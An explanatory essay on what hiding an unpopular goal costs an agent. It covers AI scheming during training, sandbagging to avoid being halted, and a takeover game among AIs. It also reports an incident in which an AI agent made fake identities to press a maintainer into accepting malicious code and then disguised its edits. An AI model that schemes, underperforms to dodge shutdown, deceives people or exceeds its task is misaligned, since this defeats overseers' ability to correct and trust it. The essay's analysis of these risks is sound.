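Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour that earns a higher score, called reward. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an advanced model might perform well in training to gain power later. He calls such a model a schemer. Much like the bookkeeper, it does what its developers want because good work keeps them from changing its goals or shutting it down. He put the chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer at about 25 per cent, for a model that pursues goals, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than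 a human.

A schemer has more to think about than a model that simply wants to do the task. It has to work out that performing well for now will serve its long-term goal, and it has to keep checking for a chance to escape or rebel. Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning might noticeably reduce its performance.

For a human liar, a small loss of time usually has no further consequences. A similar loss could matter much more in training, which reinforces whatever earns more reward. Suppose an honest model finishes 90 per cent of its tasks within the time limit, while a schemer finishes 89 per cent because it spends some of the time on its plans. If the difference is consistent, training will tend to push the model away from scheming. But on 1,000 tasks, chance alone would often produce a gap of one percentage point. Carlsmith accepts that the effect of the lost time could be drowned out by the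 other things that affect how training turns out.

He expects a bigger loss if the schemer actively undermines its developers' safety and security work while they still control it. A model that is waiting can do its best on every job. But if the developers ask a model to find security holes in a program and it deliberately leaves some in, it does the job worse, and anyone who finds the holes can mark it down. Sabotage therefore reduces the schemer's reward and risks exposure, whereas waiting mainly means giving up whatever it could have achieved in the meantime.

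Developers may be able to put scheming models at a greater disadvantage. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure, making them write out their reasoning in a form people can read, and making real chances to escape harder to tell apart from traps. If only one apparent chance in ten is real, a schemer that takes the first one it sees has a 90 per cent chance of walking into a trap. If it waits instead, it will miss real chances, even if pretending takes no effort.

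Waiting can also fail because training continues to change the model. A young spy might take a job in a foreign ministry as cover, do it well for 20 years, and find that he has become loyal to the country he was supposed to betray. A schemer's goal could drift in a similar way, because once it performs well in training whatever goal it is hiding, nothing in training keeps that goal fixed. The schemer may then eventually gain power and use it for something else, in which case it will have borne all the burdens of hiding without advancing its original goal.

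This makes scheming less worthwhile than it first appears. If, for example, the goal has a 50% chance of surviving training, and the model then has a 20% chance of gaining power, the expected value of waiting is only a tenth of the value of success. Carlsmith uses considerations like these to question whether scheming would be a good strategy, although he notes that some models might give up very little by waiting.

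The effort and the lost opportunities would probably shrink as a schemer became more capable than its overseers. If checking for a chance to rebel takes 500 words of reasoning, it adds 50 per cent to a task that needs 1,000 words but only 1 per cent to one that needs 50,000. A schemer also has less reason to hold back if its overseers can't tell excellent work from subtly flawed work. The reduction depends on the gap between the AI and whatever is checking it, so it may not happen if the developers' monitoring improves as quickly as their models.

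Carlsmith bases his case on reasoning about training rather than measurements of schemers. A direct test would compare how well two copies of a model do the same work when only one has been given a goal to hide. The test would need long tasks with real opportunities for the model to pass up, because a short quiz would measure only the effort of hiding the goal.

### When a capable AI hides its ability

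A schemer hides its goal by performing well. An AI might also perform badly on purpose to hide how capable it is, which researchers call sandbagging. Job applicants do something similar. If a warehouse manager turns away anyone with a doctorate because most of them quit within a month, even applicants who want to stay have a reason to leave the doctorate off their CVs.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a simple model of this situation. An AI may or may not be highly capable, and it may or may not be aligned, meaning that it gives weight to what people want. People can test its capability but can't see its alignment. A highly capable AI can show its ability or hide it at a cost ζ, and the test detects hiding with probability η. People then decide whether to halt the AI or let it continue, and continuing is worth V to the AI.

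Mohseni assumes that people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. An AI that shows its ability therefore gets nothing. One that hides it pays ζ and continues with probability 1 − η, so hiding pays when

ζ < (1 − η)V.

This is the same comparison that the hairdresser makes when she decides whether to keep her plan secret.

The less a mind loses by hiding a goal, the more hiders a test must detect before honesty is as good an option. Suppose continuing to pursue the goal is worth 100, hiding it subtracts 20, and the test detects 30 per cent of hiders. Hiding then yields an average of 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50, and the test would have to detect 80 per cent of hiders for honesty to be as good. If hiding subtracted only 1, the test would have to detect 99 per cent.

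The aligned AI has at least as much reason to hide as the misaligned one, because it values continuing for its own sake and may also value the good it would do for people. In this example, the AI values continuing for its own sake at 100. An aligned, capable AI would be worth 50 to people, and it gives their benefit half the weight of its own, so continuing is worth 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 125 to it.

| Chance of detection | Misaligned AI's gain from hiding | Aligned AI's gain from hiding | Which AI hides |
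|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 67.5 | Both |
| 82% | −2 | 2.5 | Only the aligned one |
| 90% | −10 | −7.5 | Neither |

When aligned and misaligned AIs both hide their goals, catching an AI hiding doesn't help us tell which kind it is. If 40 per cent of capable AIs are misaligned, then 40 per cent of the hiders that a test detects will be misaligned too. Hiding also burdens both kinds of AI, so it doesn't particularly disadvantage those with bad goals.

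Halting every capable AI can still make sense for the people in the example. If they lose 200 from each misaligned capable AI, the average capable AI is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 200 = −50 to them, while a less capable AI is worth 10. If one AI in ten is capable and all of them are honest about it, people run only the less capable ones and expect to gain 0.9 × 10 = 9 per AI. If the capable ones hide their capability and 70 per cent of them go undetected, people expect to gain only 9 − 0.1 × 0.7 × 50 = 5.5.

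Mohseni's result needs highly capable AIs to be fairly rare. Otherwise people would stop trusting low scores. Write M for what a less capable AI is worth to people and D for the expected harm from a capable one. Capable AIs can then make up at most

M / (M + (1 − η)D)

of the total, which in the example is 10 / (10 + 0.7 × 50), or about 22 per cent. Above that level, the model has no stable outcome in which each type of AI and the people testing it always make the same choice.

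The model also assumes that an AI's capability is independent of its alignment, and that people treat a hider they detect the same as an honest AI. If they imposed a further loss on detected hiders, fewer AIs would hide. With detection at 30 per cent, the misaligned AI in the example would stop hiding once that loss exceeded 50 / 0.3, or about 167, while the aligned AI would keep hiding until it reached 225.

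Mohseni's fixed value for V leaves out much of what an AI might lose by hiding. An AI that hides its ability has to keep seeming mediocre, because people may halt it as soon as it does something brilliant. If continuing under those conditions is worth 25 instead of 100, the misaligned AI expects to gain 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 from hiding. This is less than the 20 it gives up by hiding, so it does better by being honest. Sandbagging is worthwhile only if the hidden ability remains useful while hidden, or if the AI expects to use it freely later.

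Whether a well-aligned AI would hide its ability is also debatable. Mohseni's aligned AI considers only the good that it would do itself, but people in the example lose 3.5 per AI on average when every capable system hides. An AI that gave enough weight to people's interest in accurate tests would count that loss as a reason to be honest. An AI that didn't care about its own survival would expect 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 from hiding, all of it from the benefit to people, and would show its ability. The claim that aligned systems also hide is therefore true only of those that want to survive badly enough to mislead the people they care about.

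Mohseni cites work from 2025 showing that language models can already sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. He recommends against deciding whether to halt an AI on the basis of capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable system a reason to hide. If people could also reliably test alignment, and let aligned systems run however capable they were, an aligned AI would gain nothing by hiding, and only misaligned systems would still have to bear the burden of hiding.

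## Losing voluntary help and trade

An agent that hides its goal keeps other people's help until they find out. Once they know, they may refuse to trade with it even when the trade would make them money. The farmer who wants a motocross track on his land could get three such refusals in a week, each for a different reason.

The farmer's neighbour won't sell him the access strip because she objects to his plans for motocross. He would pay up to £5,000, but she would give £20,000 to avoid the noise, so they can't agree on a price. A fencing firm has no objection to motocross, but it won't give him 60 days' credit. He is going back on his promise to the parish council that he would only ever keep sheep there, so the firm doubts he will pay. The contractor likes the plan and trusts the farmer, but he fears losing business in the village if he takes the job.

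The farmer can overcome the last two refusals by paying the fencing firm in advance and compensating the contractor for lost customers. This makes the track more expensive but still possible. The neighbour's refusal is firmer, but only because she would have to live with the noise. If she lived ten miles away, she would probably sell.

### When keeping agreements pays

An agent can reduce other people's doubts by becoming the kind of agent that keeps its word. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known attempt to work out when this is worthwhile. Gauthier argues that even people who care only about their own interests have reason to accept moral limits on how they pursue them.

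Suppose two traders agree to swap goods by leaving crates for each other at night. Each does better by leaving an empty crate, whatever the other does. If both act on this, they miss a swap they both wanted, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier sets the payoff at 1 for a trader who exploits the other and 0 for the victim. Each gets u″ if both cooperate and u′ if neither does, with u″ larger than u′.

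Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does what serves it best at the time, so when trading crates of goods it sends an empty one. A constrained maximiser sends a full crate if it expects the other trader to do the same, and an empty one otherwise. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument that it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition because no other disposition does as well in dealings with people who share it.

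That would plainly be true if traders could read each other perfectly, and plainly false if they couldn't read each other at all. Gauthier assumes something in between, which he calls translucency: people can tell what others are like better than by guessing, but they make mistakes. Three probabilities then matter:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
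- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise it, while it recognises her and exploits her.
- r is the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population.

Both kinds of agent get u′ when no cooperation or exploitation takes place. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ when she cooperates and loses u′ when someone exploits her, so she can expect

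u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ when it exploits someone, so it can expect

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

The cooperative disposition pays when the first amount is larger, which means that

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population is cooperative, the two terms on the right are 2 and 1, so cooperative agents must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall victim to an exploiter they meet. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a cooperative agent expects a payoff of 0.43 and an exploiter 0.40. Raising q to 0.4 lowers the cooperative agent's expected payoff to 0.40 and raises the exploiter's to 0.47.

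The requirement gets much stricter when cooperative people are rare. With the same payoffs, the threshold is 1 + 1/r.

| Cooperative share of the population | Ratio that p/q must exceed | Highest q that still makes cooperation pay, if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 7% |
| 25% | 5 | 16% |
| 50% | 3 | 27% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 38% |

An agent's goal doesn't appear in the formula, so people can detest what a trader wants and still find that he fills his crates. But the goal can change the payoffs. Suppose a trader dislikes what her partner will do with the goods, so that a completed swap is worth only 1/2 to her instead of 2/3. If the other payoffs stay the same, the ratio needed for a cooperative disposition to benefit her doubles from 3 to 6, because she gains less from a successful swap and loses just as much from an empty crate. If she dislikes his plans so much that a completed swap is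 worth less than 1/3 to her, she will refuse however honest he is.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, accounts for a mistake that Gauthier left out, in which one cooperative agent accidentally exploits another. His larger objection is that the argument arguably works only for a single agent joining a population of people who follow fixed rules. Gauthier treats r as given, but r changes if everyone else is also deciding what kind of agent to be. If p/q is 4, then with the payoffs above, cooperation is the better choice only if more than a third of the population is already cooperative. Below that level, each person who stops cooperating gives the next one more reason to stop. According to Franssen, two rational agents would both choose the cooperative disposition only under very demanding assumptions.

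Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacks a different step in Gauthier's argument. He points out that Gauthier concedes that acting morally may be worse for an agent, and that the agent may know it. Parfit replies that a disposition can be worth having even though some of the acts it leads to are irrational. A trader who has already received a full crate from her partner, and will never see him again, only loses by sending hers. If she can abandon her disposition at that moment, her partner needs to know whether she will still be trustworthy after he has done his part, which is much harder to judge than whether she is trustworthy now.

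### How well people recognise a cheat

Gauthier's argument depends on people being able to judge strangers. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Students talked in groups of three for up to half an hour. Each student then chose in private whether to cooperate with each of the other two, and predicted what those two would do. The payoffs were three times those in the example above. If both students in a pair cooperated, they got $2 each, and if neither did, they got $1 each. If only one cooperated, that student got nothing and the other got $3.

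About 74 per cent of the choices were cooperative. Students' predictions that someone would cooperate were right about 81 per cent of the time. Their predictions that someone would defect were right about 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 26 per cent expected from guessing.

People can judge strangers to some extent, but these students weren't good enough at it to pass Gauthier's test. The percentages imply that they recognised about 89 per cent of the cooperators and mistook about 60 per cent of the defectors for cooperators. If the two members of a pair judge each other independently, p is about 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.79 and q is about 0.60 × 0.89 = 0.53. The ratio of p to q is about 1.5, but the test requires about 2.4 when 74 per cent of the population are cooperators, so a student who cared only about the money did better by defecting.

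People outside a laboratory usually have more information about each other than half an hour of conversation provides. They can ask a trader's previous customers, start with a small order, or stop dealing with someone who cheats them. These raise p or lower q. But the stakes are also higher than $3, which gives cheats more reason to work at appearing honest.

About 43 per cent of the choices that students expected to be defections were cooperative. If an unpopular goal makes an agent look untrustworthy, the agent will lose partners it would have treated fairly.

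### Why a single refusal rarely stops a sale

Even if the neighbour and the fencing firm refuse, the farmer may find someone else who will agree. Refusing is least effective when the harm from a deal is spread so thinly that hardly anyone involved feels it.

Suppose a supplier gains 2 from a sale that does harm of 1,000, spread equally over a million people, including her. The total harm is 500 times her gain, but her own share of it is only 0.001, so she comes out 1.999 ahead. If she considers only her own interests, she will sell, and so will any other supplier in her position.

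Even a weak conscience can lead the supplier to refuse the sale. If she cares about other people's losses more than one five-hundredth as much as her own, the harm will matter more to her than her gain. But if she believes the buyer will simply go to another supplier, she will expect her refusal to prevent nothing, and she will refuse only if she objects to taking part at all, regardless of the consequences.

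The law can also change her decision. If the authorities catch one sale in ten, the fine has to be about 20 to make selling unprofitable on average.

A boycott is hard to start because each victim loses only 0.001 from the sale. If avoiding the supplier's shop costs a customer 0.01 in extra travel, he loses ten times as much by joining the boycott as he lost from the sale. A boycott therefore needs people who are angry out of proportion to their own loss, but it doesn't need many. If a thousand customers leave and each was worth 0.005 in profit, the supplier loses 5, which is more than she made from the sale. Customers have to know who made the sale, so a supplier who can sell in secret has little to fear from a boycott.

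Refusal is less effective when the buyer can shop around. Suppose there are 50 suppliers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, so the buyer will almost certainly get the goods even if nearly every supplier disapproves.

Someone whose goals others oppose may pay more for goods. If the goods are worth 10 to him and normally cost 4, a sole willing supplier can charge him almost 10 and take nearly all his gain. A second willing supplier would bring the price back down, and with these numbers there is about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least two. Opposition therefore does the most damage in markets with few suppliers, or where the suppliers' reasons for refusing are connected. For example, a law that deters one bank from serving him will usually deter the others too.

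### Tobacco shares and sanctions

The stock market is a good place to measure refusal, because many investors won't own companies whose business they consider immoral, and the prices are public. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, in *The Price of Sin* (2009), compared American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies with companies in similar industries. Pension funds and other institutions under public scrutiny held less of these "sin stocks", and fewer analysts followed them. Between 1965 and 2006, sin stocks returned about a quarter of a percentage point a month (roughly 3 per cent a year) more than the comparison group, after adjusting for standard measures of risk.

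When investors demand a higher return, a company raises less money from each new share it sells. A share that pays £10 a year for ever is worth £100 to investors who want a 10 per cent return. If so many investors refuse to buy the share that the rest can demand 12 per cent, it is worth only £83, and the company has to issue about 20 per cent more shares to raise the same amount.

Later researchers have disputed whether disapproval causes the extra return. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi, in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), found that the extra return disappears after allowing for high profitability and slow growth in assets, which tend to go with high returns in any industry. Investors may also want extra compensation for the risk of lawsuits, especially for tobacco companies. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated that ethical investors' refusal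 to invest changes companies' cost of capital too little to affect what the companies do. If the companies make up a small part of the market, other investors can take over the unwanted shares without much extra risk, so they don't need a big discount.

Any effect on share prices is small or uncertain, and even a large one would do little harm to an established tobacco company that funds its investments from profits. Shares are also unusually easy to sell to other buyers. An agent that needs a particular harbour, chemical or skill has fewer alternatives if a supplier refuses, and one that needs workers may have to pay them extra to do objectionable work.

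Sanctions are a harder test because governments punish people who trade with the target. Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier estimated in 2015 that United Nations sanctions reduced a target country's income per head by about 25 per cent over ten years, and American sanctions by about 13 per cent over seven. In 2023 they and Jerg Gutmann used a different method, following countries before and after governments imposed sanctions, and found that income per head fell by 2.8 per cent over the first two years.

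These figures cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other outright, but the gap shows how uncertain the cost is. Countries often come under sanctions during a war, a coup or a crackdown, which would damage their economies anyway. The population may also bear most of the loss while the leaders whose goals caused the sanctions keep their own supplies. In that case, a fall in national income is a poor measure of how much harder it is for those leaders to achieve their goals.

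Targets also find other partners. Jamal Ibrahim Haidar's *Sanctions and Export Deflection* (2017) uses customs records to follow Iran's non-oil exports between 2006 and 2011. After sanctions tightened in 2008, two-thirds of the affected exports went to countries that weren't taking part, and Iran's total exports of these goods rose. But exporters had to cut their prices to win the new customers. Like investors who buy cheap tobacco shares, these customers could get a better deal because others had refused to buy.

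Buyers can also evade trade restrictions by getting goods through other countries. After Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, exports from the European Union and Britain to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply, and some of the goods went on to Russia. Each extra dealer takes a share, and any of them may cheat a buyer who can't take an illegal deal to court.

### Would a misaligned AI keep a bargain?

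The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks the law could make trade more attractive than crime even for a misaligned AI. He imagines a paperclip maximiser with roughly human abilities. If it steals or commits fraud, people may shut it down or lock it up, and then it makes no paperclips. If the law lets it own property and make contracts, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly, which is the better plan even if it doesn't care about people.

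In an invented example, an AI that wants paperclips could get 150 through crime, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the authorities catch it and it gets nothing, so it can expect 90 on average (0.6 × 150). If the law forbids it to own anything, honest work brings it nothing and crime is its best option. If the law lets it trade and it can earn 100 that way, it does better by staying honest, even though its goal and its chance of being caught haven't changed.

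Barnett accepts that this won't work for every AI, since one that valued stealing for its own sake would go on stealing. He thinks such goals would be rare, and that societies learned most of what people regard as decent business behaviour because it worked. When cheating starts to work, it spreads until institutions adapt. His example is students using ChatGPT to write their coursework, which schools could answer with supervised work.

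But an AI that can trade honestly can also commit crimes on the side. If the chance of getting caught in the example falls to 10 per cent, crime brings 0.9 × 150 = 135 paperclips, again more than honest trade. Property rights give the AI more to lose, but they don't remove the gain from crimes it expects to hide. Many human employees don't steal from the till even when nobody is watching, because they would be ashamed to. If AIs lack this reluctance, law enforcement needs to catch them far more often than it catches people.

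*Defect or Cooperate* illustrates how effective enforcement would have to be when the prize is large. Ten equally powerful AIs each control a tenth of the available resources, and any of them can try to seize everything. If the attempt fails, the others destroy the attacker. A paperclip maximiser that cooperates can expect a tenth of the total, provided nobody else succeeds in a takeover. If an attack has a 99 per cent chance of being stopped, cooperating is clearly better. At 90 per cent, attacking is slightly better, and the break-even point is about 91 per cent. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows why a chance of punishment that would deter a petty thief may not deter an agent that could gain everything.

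Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they consider a young AI that people could still shut down. It offers to devote a good part of the universe's resources to giving people a wonderful future if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against accepting. They doubt that training would produce anything like human honour, which they regard as a product of our particular evolution, and nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

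They also consider a case in which the AI has a strong reason to want a deal, because a reckless rival is two months away from building a second AI that would destroy both humanity and the first one. Even if the first AI could bind itself to keep a promise, people couldn't tell whether it had done so, or was lying or mistaken about how it would think later. So even an AI that would keep its promise loses the deal.

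Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of buying a used car to show how distrust can prevent trade. A working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and a salesman wants $8,000. Buying is worthwhile only if you are more than 80 per cent sure the car works. If half the cars on offer are broken and you can't tell which, the average car is worth $5,000 to you, so you walk away. An honest salesman with a good car then loses a sale that would have benefited you both. Your odds get worse if a dishonest salesman realises you can't tell the difference, because he will bring out the broken cars.

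In this version of Gauthier's problem, one side can read the other far better. An AI that understands people well could recognise the trusting ones, but they would struggle to recognise an exploitative AI, so q would be high. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the opposite extreme, in which their colleagues wrote programs that could read each other's source code. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. People can't read an AI's future decisions in this way. If they learned to, honest AIs would benefit too, because they could prove that they were honest.

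Barnett and his opponents disagree less than they seem to, because they have different AIs and different deals in mind. Barnett's paperclip maximiser is about as capable as a person, and courts can punish it. Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing an AI too powerful for anyone to punish. They accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they think a weak AI's promises won't bind the stronger AI it becomes, much as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at the age of four.

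The amount of trust needed also depends on the kind of exchange. If a company pays an AI for each parcel after it arrives, neither side has to trust the other much. If it pays for software whose faults may not appear for a year, it relies on the AI as the car buyer relies on the salesman. The most fragile deal is one in which people give up their power now for a benefit the AI would provide later. Barnett's case for trade is strongest for trades like the parcel deliveries, and it does little to justify giving up power in advance.

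### The maintainer who refused

Arguments about what AIs would do in a market are mostly speculative, but in July 2026 an AI agent tried to get help from real people who had good reason to refuse. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes what happened. The institute had set several models a cyber security challenge, with internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 of the 122 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

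In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A volunteer called a maintainer has to approve each change. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

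An honest request would probably have failed, since few maintainers would knowingly add malicious code to their own project. The agent needed a person's consent, so it invented people who seemed to support the change. The maintainer could refuse without knowing who or what was behind the accounts, because he could judge the code itself. Someone whose only evidence about a deal is the other side's promise has nothing similar to check. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

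The agents had some success getting help from other AIs. One agent left public messages on the website that hosted the project, offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. They had all been given the same task, so their goals didn't conflict. An agent that people refuse to help may get more help from copies of itself.

The incident is weak evidence about misaligned goals, because the agent was trying to complete the task AISI had given it, and people objected to its methods. AISI had also misconfigured some of the prompts, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told it not to deceive people. In some runs, however, it behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed. In a passage from the technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026),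 AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the details. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, but says it plans to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, conduct an independent review. AISI's investigation has so far found no real-world harm.

Refusal is less effective as a punishment when the offender can return under a new name, as the agent thought of doing. A builder who cheats people in a small town soon runs out of customers because everyone recognizes him. But an AI agent that can open a new account in a few minutes can leave its bad reputation behind, unless the people it approaches insist on knowing who it is or, like the maintainer, check what they are getting.

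## Finding and keeping recruits

Someone who joins an organisation with an unpopular goal has to keep working for something she may object to, whereas a supplier's involvement can end with the sale. She usually learns enough to do a lot of damage if she changes her mind. The organisation therefore has to pay people enough to overcome their objections. It also has to tell sincere recruits from informers, which gets harder as pay rises, because higher pay attracts people who don't care about the goal.

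### What people charge for work they object to

In *What price the moral high ground?* (1996), Frank argues that if a charity and a company whose product causes serious illness offered advertising copywriters the same pay, too many would apply to the charity and too few to the company, which would have to raise its pay. In a large sample of college graduates, he found that even crude measures of a job's moral satisfaction explained differences in pay better than the usual measures of skill and training. *The price of morals* found a similar pattern among business economists, who earned less in the most morally satisfying sectors.

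Scandals can also put applicants off. Frank quotes an electrical industry executive on recruiting after the price-fixing case: "The students really quiz us since the indictments."

*Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) uses Swiss wage records and two laboratory experiments to study whether workers demand more pay for work they consider immoral. The researchers asked people to rate how immoral various industries were and compared the ratings with wages in the national labour force survey. With ratings from 303 people in a broadly representative sample, wages were 9.1 per cent higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, after adjusting for factors such as workers' experience and the industry's sales. Two other versions of the test gave 7.4 and 14.8 per cent. These wage gaps don't prove that workers demand extra pay for work they object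 to, because jobs differ in many other ways, and weapons makers and lenders may pay well for reasons that the adjustments miss.

The experiments avoid this problem by changing only the morality of the job. In one, 240 people competed in small markets for work advising a stranger which of ten options to pick. In some markets the advice was harmless. In others, the worker had to recommend the one option that paid the stranger nothing and reduced a UNICEF donation by the cost of treating one child for malaria, while claiming that it would save the most children. The harmful job paid on average 2.58 Swiss francs more per round than the harmless one, where pay settled near 2.90. The gap grew over the 15 rounds, even though people who refused the work could see what the others were earning.

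People might refuse such work to prevent the harm, or because they don't want to be the one who does it. In the second experiment, refusing could not prevent the harm, because the computer filled any job that people turned down. The workers had to spread a false statement about gun violence and move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Even so, in the last five rounds this job paid about 1.6 times as much as a version that moved money the other way. One participant walked out and gave up substantial earnings, knowing this would not change the donations.

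How much an employer has to pay depends on how many people it needs. In Schneider and colleagues' model, a worker takes a job if

w − c − km ≥ u,

where w is the wage, c is the effort involved, m is how immoral the job seems, k is how much this worker minds, and u is what she would get otherwise. Everyone receives the same wage, so the extra pay has to cover km for the most reluctant worker the employer still needs.

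Imagine a landmine factory in a town with 100 welders, all of whom earn £600 a week elsewhere. Twenty don't mind making landmines, and the rest would do it only for £750. If the factory needs 15 welders, it can pay the ordinary wage. If it needs 40, it has to pay all of them £750, which adds £6,000 a week to its wage bill. A small group with an unpopular goal may therefore be able to recruit at the ordinary wage, and have to pay more only when it needs more people than those who don't mind the goal.

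Recruits who don't mind doing harmful work may also be less honest. Before the advice market opened, Schneider and colleagues gave participants a chance to earn more by lying about a die roll at someone else's expense, and 27.5 per cent of them did. In the markets for harmful advice, these liars offered to work about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for everyone else. These rates imply that liars made up more than a third of the people who did the harmful work. The experiment didn't test whether they would also cheat an employer, but people hired for their lack of scruples might do so.

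Recruits with scruples can also be a problem, because they may do less than they were hired to do. In the gun experiment, workers on the harmful job could pay 0.20 francs to move less money to the National Rifle Association, and they did so about a third of the time. An employer who wanted the harm done would have paid a higher wage for this work and got less than it asked for. Workers on the beneficial job were only half as likely to pay the same amount to do more good. Schneider and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the higher wage for harmful work may have made the payment easier to afford.

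### What a good reputation saves

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, hired people through two online marketplaces and told some of them about the employer's good works or intentions. In the larger experiment, 434 workers named the lowest pay they would accept for a one-minute task. Those who had read about the company's charitable donations asked for an average of 14.0 cents, compared with 15.8 cents for the others, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance. The effect was clearer among workers with perfect ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed most of that difference.

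In the smaller experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry work worth around $100. Their average bid was $73 if they had read that the company wanted to be socially responsible and $131 if they hadn't. That is 44 per cent lower, but the gap shrinks from $58 to about $30 without a few very high bids. The company's message also promised excellent service to customers, so it may have made the company look better run as well as kinder.

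Burbano's survey suggests that workers cared largely about how the employer would treat them. Those who took the donations as a sign of good treatment asked for almost 4 cents less than those who didn't. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the fencing firm's refusal to give the motocross farmer credit. A recruit may want more money from an employer that harms outsiders because she expects it to cheat her too. If so, the employer could save money by paying her weekly in advance, but this wouldn't reduce the pay demanded by someone who objects to the work itself.

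Reputation may also affect who applies. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a data-entry firm and advertised jobs in 12 American cities, varying the wage and how much they told job seekers about the firm's social work. Raising the wage from $11 to $15 an hour increased applications by about 32 per cent, and describing the social work increased them by about 24 per cent. The workers attracted by the description were also faster and more accurate. The researchers estimate that hiring them cut the cost of each unit of work by roughly a quarter, although this estimate depends on their model of how workers behave.

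An employer with a bad reputation doesn't necessarily lose its best applicants, because the effects of a bad reputation may not be the opposite of those of a good one. In Schneider and colleagues' second experiment, people demanded more pay for harmful work than for neutral work, but they didn't accept less for beneficial work. Hedblom and Burbano compared employers with a good reputation to employers about whom workers knew very little, so their results are only indirect evidence about employers whom people dislike.

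### Telling recruits from informers

A secret group that admits an informer may lose everyone he has met, whereas the landmine factory can simply dismiss a bad welder. If 1 per cent of applicants are informers and a group admits 50 people without checking them, its chance of admitting at least one informer is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent.

Checking applicants reduces this risk, but it also turns away sincere people, so the recruiter has to approach more candidates, any of whom might go to the police. The table assumes each person he approaches has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting him.

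| Screening | People approached to admit 50 | Chance of admitting an informer | Chance that someone reports the recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40% | 22% |
| Rejects 90% of informers and 50% of sincere applicants | 101 | 10% | 40% |
| Rejects 99% of informers and 80% of sincere applicants | 252 | 2% | 72% |

With these invented numbers, strict screening protects the group but puts the recruiter at high risk of being reported. He can lower both risks by looking among people he already knows, since fewer of them are likely to be informers or to report him. *The recruiter's dilemma* (Hegghammer, 2013) cites research on Italian left-wing terrorism in the 1970s which found that most recruits already had friends in the organisation. But a recruiter has a limited number of friends he can trust, so a group that recruits this way will grow slowly.

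Hegghammer treats recruitment as a game of trust. The recruiter wants people who are loyal, careful and willing to fight, but he can't see these qualities, and an informer will try to imitate whatever the recruiter looks for. The solution is to look for signs that are worth giving for a sincere recruit but not for an informer. Suppose getting in is worth 10 to both. A sign whose burden is 2 for the sincere recruit and 15 for the informer will keep the informer out. Praising Osama bin Laden is easy for either, so it proves very little, whereas a battle wound from Afghanistan is hard to fake.

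Hegghammer applied this idea to al-Qaida's campaign in Saudi Arabia between 2002 and 2006. His accounts of how people joined came from the group's magazines, films and biographies of dead members, and from press interviews with prisoners. The recruiters preferred war veterans to radicals from other networks. They also liked people who knew poetry or wept during prayer, presumably because an outsider would struggle to fake either. They were reluctant to recruit in mosques or on the internet, where sympathisers might seem easiest to find.

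Hegghammer's evidence is limited. He had no first-hand accounts from the recruiters, the group wrote its biographies as propaganda, and the Saudi government wanted to use the prisoners' interviews to discredit the group. He also studied only one campaign, and he expects the useful signs to differ from country to country.

The QAP's goal limited who would join even before it screened anyone. *Recruitment to the QAP* (Hegghammer, 2012) describes the campaign as radical even by the standards of Saudi jihadists, because members would carry out suicide bombings in Riyadh instead of fighting abroad. They also knew that the government would probably respond far more harshly.

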